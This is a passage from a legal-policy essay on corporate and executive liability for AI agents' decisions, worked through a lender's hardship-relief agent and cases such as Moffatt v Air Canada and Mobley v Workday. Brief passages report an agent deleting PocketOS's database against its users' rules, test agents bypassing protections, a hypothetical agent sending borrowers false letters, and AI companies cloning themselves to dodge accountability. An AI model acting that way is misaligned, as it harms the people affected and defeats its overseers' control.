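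Once a fault appears, speed matters more than the quality of the file. Suppose a complaint on Monday leads the chief risk officer to the refusals of people with two employers, and the vendor expects the correction to take three weeks. Waiting would add about 120 unlawful refusals over 15 working days, all after the officer knew of the fault. The officer could prevent them without switching off the whole agent. The agent could keep granting relief while every proposed refusal of a borrower on sick leave goes to a caseworker until the correction works.

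## Liability that does not depend on what the officer knew

A chief risk officer who takes every precaution in that table, and stops the bad refusals on the day the complaint arrives, would have a good defence against a UK regulator. The lender would have a weaker one, because if the law entitled those borrowers to relief, the lender broke the law each time the agent refused one of them, whatever anyone at the company knew. A few rules put executives in nearly the same position.

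### Whose words and whose decision

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

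Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal first attributed the chatbot's words to the airline and then decided separately that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. Air Canada had offered no information about how the chatbot worked, and an airline that could prove careful testing might have won. *Who Owns the Agent?*, an article on accountability for autonomous systems, goes further than the ruling when it concludes that a company is responsible for whatever acts on its website.

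In 2025, OpenAI won a case of this kind in Georgia, brought by a radio host over false statements ChatGPT had generated about him. Petrin points out that both decisions treated the output as the company's own and then examined what the company had done. He adds that courts have so far declined to hold developers strictly liable merely for releasing a system they know can make mistakes.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let part of the case go ahead. American anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged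 that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which they traditionally do themselves. The agent in Lin's reasoning was the company, and she treated the software's rejections as Workday's conduct, seeing no reason to distinguish them from rejections by people.

In Mobley v. Workday, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims, which do not require intent. Under disparate impact law, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. These claims do not require anyone at Workday to have known what the software was doing to older applicants.

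In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminated.

Petrin notes that Lin objected to how the software made the decisions and to the results, not to the use of software to make them. He also warns that her reasoning rests on anti-discrimination statutes and may not extend beyond them. A borrower whom the lender's agent refused might try to sue the vendor on similar grounds, but doing so would not release the lender.

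### Autonomy as an excuse

California has enacted part of this approach. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 bars defendants only from arguing that the AI acted on its own. A defendant can still raise any other defence, offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame. In a Californian court, the lender could argue that no reasonable lender would have foreseen trouble with borrowers who have two employers, or that the vendor was mostly at fault. The borrower must also prove everything the underlying claim requires. AB 316 is not limited to companies, so the same rules would apply to an officer whom a borrower managed to sue personally.

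British regulators have taken a similar position without new legislation. In March, the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, issued *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The guidance holds a business as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If an agent handles refunds, the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review its exchanges with customers regularly. It also wants faster corrections when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable people, and the lender's agent deals with both.

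The four regulators in the DRCF followed on 30 October with a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to "personal AI agents". A borrower might use a personal agent to apply for hardship relief, whereas the lender's agent decides the application. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers with the regulators' expectations of firms that bring personal agents to market. The CMA's guidance is a better authority than either document on a company that uses an agent to make decisions about its customers.

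Richard Nevinson of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, calls this a strong warning to companies that use AI, as well as those that build it. But the ICO had penalised nobody. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, says the ICO had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents under test had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO also conceded that current methods of training large models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents. Neely, who advises companies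 on governance, concludes that boards should name an owner for every agent now but not expect existing rules to settle every hard case.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected at a Reuters event on 25 September to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his claim that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

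That is not always true. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke the written rules its users had given it. Brinsa, a consultant, responds that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given, and that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do. This is a better argument than Ferguson's because it holds even when the agent disobeys. It also helps identify which individuals may be responsible, since somebody issued the credentials and decided which actions needed approval.

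Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law. Ferguson himself argued for a knowledge requirement in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews. He said the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. A lender that uses an agent on its own customers differs from Rytr because the lender itself refuses the borrowers.

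### Harm nobody foresaw, and offences that need intent

The agent's act can be attributed to the company without being wrongful under the applicable rule, which is how the two rare exceptions that Petrin allows can arise.

Some harm cannot be foreseen even with reasonable care. Suppose the vendor updates its model on the same day that a large employer changes the layout of its payslips. Together, the changes cause the agent to refuse 300 borrowers before staff notice at lunchtime and stop it. The lender had tested the update, but no sensible test would have included the new payslips. A borrower who sues for negligence should lose. Even strict liability for defective products may not help, because, as Petrin notes, foreseeability can be a factor in deciding whether a product is defective.

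But if a statute or the loan contract entitles the borrower to relief, the lender has to grant it even if nobody was careless. The exception for unforeseeable harm is also narrower if only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, because every lender knows that an agent will wrongly refuse some people. Unforeseeable harm is therefore a valid defence to some claims, but companies will probably also plead it in cases where it doesn't apply.

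The other situation arises when an offence requires intent or knowledge that nobody had. Suppose the lender tells the agent to keep relief within a budget, and the agent starts sending eligible borrowers letters saying they have no legal right to ask for it. A caseworker who knowingly sent such letters could be guilty of fraud. The agent's letters are just as false, but no one at the lender knows about them.

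Petrin counts this as a true gap only if the victims cannot rely on negligence instead. Here they probably could, much as Moffatt did, which makes the gap smaller. They would recover their losses, but there would be no conviction for fraud, with its heavier penalties and public condemnation. That matters if the criminal law is meant to do more than compensate people.

A prosecutor could rely on wilful blindness if an officer suspected what the letters contained and avoided reading them. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to show that someone else in the company knew what they contained.

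### Adding up what employees know

The best-known American case on pooling employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

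The lender could have the same problem. A tester knows that the agent misreads applications from people with two employers, a lawyer knows that such people are entitled to relief, and a complaints clerk has seen three of them refused. The tester, the lawyer and the clerk don't realise that the lender is breaking the law, but a court that pooled their knowledge could find that the lender knew.

Courts disagree about pooling employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected pooling as proof of knowledge. It was concerned that a company could be liable for knowing fraud when no single employee knew enough to recognise the fraud. That concern is reasonable for any serious offence, since the three employees at the lender might all be blameless.

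Pooling has a more basic difficulty with AI agents. It combines what people know, and when an agent makes the decisions, people may not know the relevant facts. If nobody tested how the agent handles borrowers with two employers and no complaint has arrived, the facts exist only in the agent's logs, and it is not clear that the law counts those logs as anyone's knowledge. Pooling therefore helps less as agents replace the employees whose knowledge it would combine.

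Combining what different employees knew also works better for proving knowledge of facts than for proving intent, because three innocent people do not together have a plan to deceive anyone. In the Bank of New England case, the prosecution had to prove that the bank acted wilfully as well, and the court looked for separate evidence of this in the bank's indifference to its reporting duties.

Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud even if no senior manager took part, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. However, an employee, agent or other associated person must have committed the fraud. Software is probably not a person for this purpose, so the lender's false letters might fall outside the offence.

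Even where pooling succeeds, the knowledge is the lender's and not the chief risk officer's.

### Executives liable because of their authority

Federal food and drug law is the main area of American law in which an executive can commit a crime without knowing that anything is wrong. Shipping adulterated or misbranded food or drugs between states is a misdemeanour, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. The responsible corporate officer doctrine extends liability to executives who had the authority to prevent the offence.

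The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were misbranded or too weak. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted him. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had placed the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that customers could not protect themselves, whereas the people running the business at least had an opportunity to learn of the danger.

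*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted his staff, who told him the manager in charge was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

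The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The prosecution must show that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the executive failed to do so. A title alone is not enough. An executive who claims to have been powerless to prevent or correct the violation must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive had the power. The Court said the law demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible".

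The rule was easy to tolerate when the penalty was a $250 fine, but *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) involved prison sentences. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. His son Peter was its chief operating officer. Both pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still sentenced each of them to three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow imprisonment for an offence without a guilty mind.

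The DeCosters lost their appeal by two votes to one. The trial judge had found that they knew or should have known of the conditions that created the risk, including rodents and poor sanitation. Judge Gruender, whose vote was decisive, agreed to the sentences because he read this as a finding of negligence. Judge Beam, who dissented, thought the evidence did not show a guilty mind sufficient for prison. So two of the three judges wanted some personal fault before an executive went to prison, even under a rule usually described as requiring none.

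A conviction can also end an officer's career. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, the company that sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug, as responsible officers. The government then barred them from doing business with federal health programmes for 12 years. An appeals court later accepted that the offence could justify a ban but found that the government had not adequately explained the length of this one.

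### Whether an officer can be powerless over an agent

None of this law covers loans. Suppose instead that a food wholesaler uses an agent to read laboratory results and release 4,000 pallets a day from its warehouses, and the agent releases eight that are contaminated. Each of those shipments could be an offence. The chief operating officer says it was impossible to stop them because the agent releases a pallet every seven seconds and nobody could follow its decisions.

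That may be true at the moment of release. But liability under *Park* also depends on whether the officer could have prevented the violation in the first place. This officer could have kept people in charge of releases, made the agent hold any pallet with an unusual result, or delayed each lorry long enough for a second check. An officer who gave up the ability to intervene would be using their own decision as an excuse.

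Two appeals court decisions from 1976 suggest how judges would respond. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.*, birds got into a Hawaiian wholesaler's warehouse and contaminated the rice. The company argued that it had tried other measures and was waiting to build a large wire cage around the food. The court rejected this impossibility defense because the company could have built the cage sooner. In *United States v. Starr*, an executive blamed a janitor who had not followed his instructions to deal with mice. The court held that an executive's duty includes anticipating the failings of the people they delegate to. The same reasoning might apply to an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

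This argument can be taken too far. An officer could always have declined to use the agent, just as a wholesaler could always avoid selling contaminated food by closing. If that option were enough to defeat the defence of powerlessness, the defence would never succeed. The *Hata* court compared the company's conduct with a practical alternative, the cage. For the wholesaler, the obvious alternative is to have people release the pallets, as they did last year. That comparison will become less convincing once every competitor uses agents and few people remember how to do the work by hand.

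The defence should be strongest for an officer who lacked authority over the agent. Suppose the parent company imposed the agent, and the wholesaler's head of quality asked in writing to pause it but was refused. The head of quality was responsible for the problem but had no power to fix it, so prosecutors would look at whoever rejected the request. An officer might also succeed if contaminated pallets left before anyone could detect that the vendor had changed the agent overnight, in breach of its contract. The prosecution would still ask why the contract or the software had allowed an unannounced change.

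No court appears to have decided such a case, and these predictions are drawn from cases about birds and mice. Still, the defence fits poorly when the officer chose the agent and could have limited it or switched it off. Premise 3, that responsibility does not shrink along with knowledge, is strongest here.

### What executives certify about financial controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, takes a different approach. It makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company sign a certificate with its regular financial reports. Under section 302, they certify that:

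- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly;
- they are responsible for internal controls, and have designed them so that important information reaches them; and
- they have evaluated the controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

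Section 906 adds a criminal offence. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful. The prosecution must therefore prove knowledge, unlike in the food and drug cases.

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under these provisions. All five people who had been its finance chief pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His signature on the reports had not been enough to prove in a criminal court what he knew. Four years later, an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a derivative suit, which had a lower standard of proof.

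The certificate could still be useful against an officer who says they did not know what an agent was doing. Suppose the lender is listed in the United States and uses an agent to estimate losses on its loans. The finance chief may not know that the estimates are wrong, but does know whether anyone evaluated the controls over the agent, because the certificate describes the signatory's own work. A finance chief who signed without an evaluation would knowingly be making a false statement.

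This pushes executives to find out, and many ask managers below them to sign similar statements. It can also become a routine in which everyone signs because the person below has signed. The certificate covers financial reporting, so eight wrongful refusals a day would fall under it only if the resulting compensation, fines or lost business became large enough to matter to the accounts. The chief risk officer would not normally be one of the two signatories.

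Section 304 of the Act applies even to executives who did nothing wrong. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can recover bonuses and profits on company shares that the chief executive and finance chief received in the following year. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the regulator did not accuse him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud.

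### How few officers these rules reach

Rules that tie liability to an executive's position apply only in particular fields or to particular posts. The table compares the main American examples with the lender's case.

| Rule | What makes an officer liable | Could it reach the lender's chief risk officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drug law | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | No, it does not cover lending |
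| Clean Water Act offences | Responsibility for an activity that broke the law, plus negligence or knowledge | No, for the same reason |
| Repayment of bonuses under section 304 | Being chief executive or finance chief when misconduct leads to a restatement | No, it is the wrong post |
| FTC orders to change conduct | Taking part in an unfair or deceptive practice, or having authority to control it | Possibly, if the lender is not a bank |

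The Clean Water Act expressly lets prosecutors charge a "responsible corporate officer", but its main offences still require negligence or knowledge. The term can therefore have a narrower effect than it does in food law.

Prosecutors also use the food and drug rule selectively. The FDA's procedures manual allows the agency to recommend a misdemeanour prosecution even if the officer did not know of the violation, but it lists knowledge as a relevant factor, along with how obvious the violation was and whether it was part of a pattern. An executive whose AI agent made one undetectable mistake is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted, although the statute might allow the charge.

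The FTC's power is the broadest of the four because it covers most consumer businesses. Courts have let it obtain an order against an executive who had authority to control a deceptive practice, without proof that the executive knew of it. To make the executive pay, the FTC has generally had to show more, such as knowledge, reckless indifference or deliberate avoidance of the truth. The FTC named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, in its case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures exposed data on about 2.5 million people. Under the settlement, which became final in 2023, Rellas paid no money but must set up a security programme at any future company that collects data on more than 25,000 people and where he holds a senior role of the kind the settlement describes.

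## Proposals for closing the gap

Few officers run food companies or certify financial reports, so most who hand decisions to an AI agent face only the ordinary rules. Reformers have proposed mandatory human oversight, logging and named owners, which should help officers know more about what their AI agents do. Other proposals, including company liability, strict liability and treating AI as a legal agent, would put more of the responsibility on the company. Personal penalties would give officers a stronger reason not to breach their duties.

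### Requiring people to oversee the system

The EU's AI Act has oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so the lender's 40 daily checks could comply if they worked.

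Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check which date is now in force.

The lender would also have to work out whether its agent is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, along with customer service agents that feed into credit decisions. A hardship agent judges whether someone can keep paying, but the lender could argue that the credit decision was the one it made years earlier, when it granted the loan. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

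California's legislature has passed the No Robo Bosses Act, a narrower rule for employers. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bill would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would need a human to corroborate the output. In mid-September the bill was awaiting the governor's signature or veto.

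The main objection to all these rules is that human approval can become a formality, as the experiments on human review suggest. If the lender had four caseworkers approve all 4,000 decisions, each would have about 29 seconds per file. A record showing that a person had approved every refusal would help the chief risk officer's defence, but the officer would learn almost nothing from it about the refusals.

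Defenders can reply that Article 14 already refers to the danger of trusting a system too readily, so a regulator could check both that oversight exists and that it works. In 2022 Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms and public policy, proposed a similar rule for governments, under which an agency would have to produce evidence that people can do the job before relying on human oversight. For the lender, that could mean planting unlawful refusals among the files and publishing how many the reviewers catch. An officer would learn much more from that figure than from a count of approvals.

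### Logs, alerts and a named owner

A duty to keep logs helps an officer only if someone also has a duty to report what they show. Suppose the law made the lender sort each day's decisions into 500 groups by borrowers' circumstances, and alert the chief risk officer whenever the agent refused everyone in a group. The agent normally refuses a quarter of requests, but it refuses all eight borrowers a day who are on sick leave from two employers. The chance of eight refusals in a row at the normal rate is tiny:

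0.25^8 ≈ 1 in 65,000

The officer would therefore get an alert on the first day. If all 500 groups had eight people and the normal refusal rate, the officer would get a false alarm only about once every 131 working days. By comparison, the daily sample of 40 has a 45% chance of catching nothing in two weeks.

The calculation assumes that the lender records second jobs and sick leave in a form that software can sort. Real groups would also vary in size and refusal rate, and the officer could still ignore the alert. But this rule doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand which borrowers the agent treats unlawfully.

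Nannini and colleagues think a provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, including the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A named owner would need the same list. Neely's advice to name an owner for every agent and the OCC's suggestion of named executives both resemble the UK regime for senior managers. Naming one person is meant to give that person a reason to find out what the agent does, and to prevent them from later saying it was another department's job.

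The danger is that the company names someone with no real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching an automated system. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

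At the lender, a team leader could end up as the named owner of an agent even though other people had chosen its instructions, sample size and vendor. The lender could avoid this by giving the job only to someone who can pause the agent, change its limits and pay for more checks. It could test this by asking the owner to stop the agent on a normal working day. If the owner needs permission from two managers, one of those managers should be the owner instead. A chief risk officer who chose the daily sample and can stop the agent isn't a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, even if the fault came as a surprise.

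### Making the company answer

Petrin would reduce the role of personal fault. He thinks a company should owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake. A court would ask whether the organisation as a whole met an objective standard of care. Managers would be "stewards" who make sure suitable systems, processes and controls are in place, and their part in particular decisions would matter much less in law. He offers this as a long-term direction, partly because he expects AI to become so capable that it may be unwise to keep humans making the decisions.

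Asking officers about things they can know would narrow the accountability gap. A lender's chief risk officer, for example, may never see that an AI agent refused a particular borrower, but can find out whether anyone tested the agent on people with two jobs.

The proposal could weaken deterrence, because shareholders pay the company's fine, perhaps years after the officer has collected a bonus and left. Petrin worries that giving AI systems legal personality might let people and companies avoid accountability, and a critic could object that making the company liable in place of its managers might let managers do the same. Defenders could reply that the company can dismiss the officer or recover the bonus, and that stewards would still have a personal duty to maintain good controls. But Petrin does not say how badly a steward would have to fail to be liable, and he leaves open whether managers'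 personal liability will remain relevant. If Delaware kept its bad-faith test, careless stewards would usually not be liable.

Strict liability would go further by making the company pay without proof of carelessness. Petrin sees three advantages: it avoids the problem of attributing fault to a company, does not depend on what any individual did, and leaves victims with less to prove. But he rejects it as a general rule because the risks of AI vary so much between uses. An agent that books meeting rooms, for example, hardly needs the same regime as one that drives a lorry. He accepts that it may suit particular uses.

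Hardship relief might be one of them, since the lender holds nearly all the evidence and a sick borrower would struggle to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help this borrower. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the cost of a wrongly refused payment pause.

Strict liability also gives a company little reason to look for victims who have not complained. The lender wrongly refuses about 2,000 people a year. If one in ten realises it and claims, the lender compensates 200 people, and searching its logs would give it another 1,800 to compensate. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring the company to search for everyone affected once it finds a fault.

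### Treating the AI as a legal agent

Lawmakers could also let courts treat an AI system as the company's legal agent. Its acts would then count against the company much as an employee's do, or as a senior executive's do if the system had enough authority. Petrin cites Mihailis Diamantis, who set out a "labor model" of this kind in 2023.

Petrin doubts the proposal because a claimant would still have to show that the software had committed every element of a wrong and had acted within the tasks the company gave it. He also thinks that existing law already covers most cases. But the proposal could help where an offence requires knowledge or intent that no person had, such as when the lender's agent sends borrowers false letters about their rights. A statute would then have to specify what counts as the software's knowledge.

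A draft bill in Delaware, dated 2 June 2026, would make software a company's legal agent and define what it knows.

### Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would make agents like Luna the legal managers of a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). A state committee would have to approve each AIC, for a test of up to 24 months. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill, which would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass.

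An AIC would have a single owner, called the member, which for these tests would have to be a company or similar entity rather than an individual. An individual could act on the owner's behalf.

The draft makes the AI manager an agent of the AIC and presumes that both know any fact the software holds or can derive. It also presumes that the software intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The first presumption would largely settle whether an AIC knows what is in its unread logs. If an AIC handled the lender's hardship requests, the law would presume that it knew about the wrongful refusals from the first morning, even if no person did.

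The presumption does not extend to the owner, who is normally not liable for the AIC's debts. Spotlight Delaware reports that the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described protecting owners from liability for the AI's actions as one of the bill's aims. The owner can be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or knowingly or carelessly let it operate outside its stated purpose. Under the draft, a violation is also willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited the conduct, which is much easier to prove than Delaware's usual bad faith standard. But an owner who never looked at the refusals could argue that it had not "used" the AIC to break the law.

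The owner also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. However, only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing these duties would normally require the owner to sue itself. A bankruptcy trustee or a court-appointed receiver might be able to sue instead.

The capital rules may put more pressure on the owner. Part of the owner's protection applies only if the AIC had enough capital at the time of the alleged act, after counting contingent liabilities (debts that depend on future events, such as a successful claim). Suppose the AIC starts with $1 million more than it needs and makes eight wrongful refusals a day, each creating a $2,000 liability. At $16,000 a day, the spare capital would run out on the 63rd working day, perhaps before anyone had found the fault. A claimant could then argue that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or agent, and that the owner should pay. The owner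 must also top up the capital, and creditors can enforce that duty.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the plan's liability shield is too generous and poorly justified. It also reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state plans. In July, before Comer's request, supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that giving an agent a legal form makes its conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

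That argument is convincing for software that no company is responsible for, but much weaker for the lender, which borrowers can already sue. The useful new idea is the presumption of knowledge, which legislators could apply to ordinary companies without giving anyone new protection from liability.

In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could clone themselves to escape accountability. The Delaware draft would block the simplest way of doing this by barring one AIC from owning another and requiring the committee to approve each test. It would also require the AI manager to document every action and the owner to be technically able to shut the agent down. The state could inspect the records, but most of those it received would be exempt from public disclosure.

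### Penalties for executives

Some reformers want executives to face larger financial penalties, or prison, when their companies cause serious harm. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed the Corporate Executive Accountability Act, which did not pass. It would have made negligent executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue liable to up to a year in prison for a first offence. One trigger was a civil violation affecting the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or any state. The lender's 2,000 wrongful refusals a year would not meet that threshold even in Wyoming, the least populous state, where 1% of the population is more than 5,000 people.

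If a penalty applies only to officers who knew of a problem, raising the penalty gives them a stronger reason not to find out. A negligence rule removes much of the advantage of not knowing, because an officer can be liable for failing to look.

The usual objection to penalties is that frightened officers will avoid useful AI, and the UK's Treasury Committee heard that this may already be happening. An agent that shortens the wait for hardship relief could prevent many borrowers from falling further behind. Supporters of penalties can reply that the law should judge a decision to keep the existing process by the same standard. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 20 people a day and the agent wrongly refuses eight, an officer who keeps using caseworkers for fear of penalties has not made the safer choice. But officers are unlikely to be prosecuted for leaving an old process alone, so their fear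 of adopting AI is rational.

Heavier penalties would also make it more tempting for senior people to name a junior colleague as the agent's owner. To prevent this, penalties would have to fall on whoever has the authority to change the system, regardless of the organisation chart.

### Insurers and the officer's own money

How much a claim costs an officer personally also depends on insurance. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers legal costs and many settlements. It is especially valuable in derivative suits, because Delaware generally lets a company pay an officer's legal costs but not the settlement. Insurers paid the whole settlement in the first Boeing case.

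Some insurers now exclude AI. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law, Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and some other policies. It covers claims arising from:

- any use, deployment or development of AI;
- statements about AI;
- alleged breaches of laws on AI; and
- demands or legal requirements to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks.

Berkley also defines AI so broadly that the exclusion might cover the lender's old scoring software as well as the new agent. A claim that the chief risk officer failed to supervise the agent would almost certainly arise from its use.

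PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported in January that AIG, Berkley and other insurers were seeking regulators' approval to exclude AI risks from D&O and general liability policies, and warned that claims over biased lending algorithms could go uncovered. However, an expert quoted in Business Insurance's *Companies seek to reduce AI-related D&O liability* said that D&O insurers generally do not exclude claims based on a particular trigger such as AI. A new standard exclusion for generative AI is optional and applies to general liability policies (Jones Day, 2026), so it would not by itself remove an officer's D&O cover.

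The change may be hard to notice. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through revised definitions and standard terms, and that a company could hold several policies without any of them fully covering an AI claim. PropertyCasualty360 notes that a company may lose its policy if it does not disclose its existing AI risks, and the lender cannot disclose agents that its staff use in secret. Business Insurance reports that the company's policy may not cover a chief AI officer or similar executive. Anyone the lender names as the owner of an agent should therefore check whether the policy covers them before accepting the job.

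An insurance exclusion increases an officer's personal exposure without any change in the law, however careful the officer was. It may also hurt the company. If a lender's chief risk officer owes it $50 million but has only $2 million, a successful derivative suit recovers little without insurance. If insurers instead charged lower premiums to companies with tested agents and working alerts, companies would have a reason to adopt both.

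The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says Delaware's AIC, a company that AI could run, is arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance. The draft lets an AIC insure its owner, but an AIC managed by software may have no directors or officers to cover.

### What would change for the lender's chief risk officer

The table takes each change separately and assumes that the agent keeps refusing the same eight borrowers a day until someone finds the fault.

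| Change | What the chief risk officer would know | What the officer would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight on the EU model | How well reviewers catch errors, if the lender tests them, and any wrongful refusals they recognise | Little new personally, since the duties fall mainly on the lender |
| Logs with automatic alerts | The pattern of refusals, probably on the first day | Acting on the alert, since ignoring it could be bad faith |
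| A named owner | Whatever the owner's authority and budget allow them to find out | The agent's performance, even where other departments run parts of it |
| Company liability, with managers as stewards | No more than now, unless better controls reveal it | The quality of the testing and checks |
| Strict liability | The cost of the errors that borrowers discover | Nothing new personally, since the lender pays |
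| The AI as a legal agent | No more than now | Nothing new personally, though the law might treat the lender as knowing |
| A separate AIC for hardship decisions | Whatever the officer looks up, since the lender as owner could open every record | The existing duty to the lender, including oversight of what it owns |
| Prison or fines for negligence | More, if fear leads the officer to investigate | Careless design or supervision, at the risk of their own money or freedom |
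| An AI exclusion in the D&O policy | Perhaps more, from the insurer's questions at renewal | The same duties as now, with no insurer to pay |

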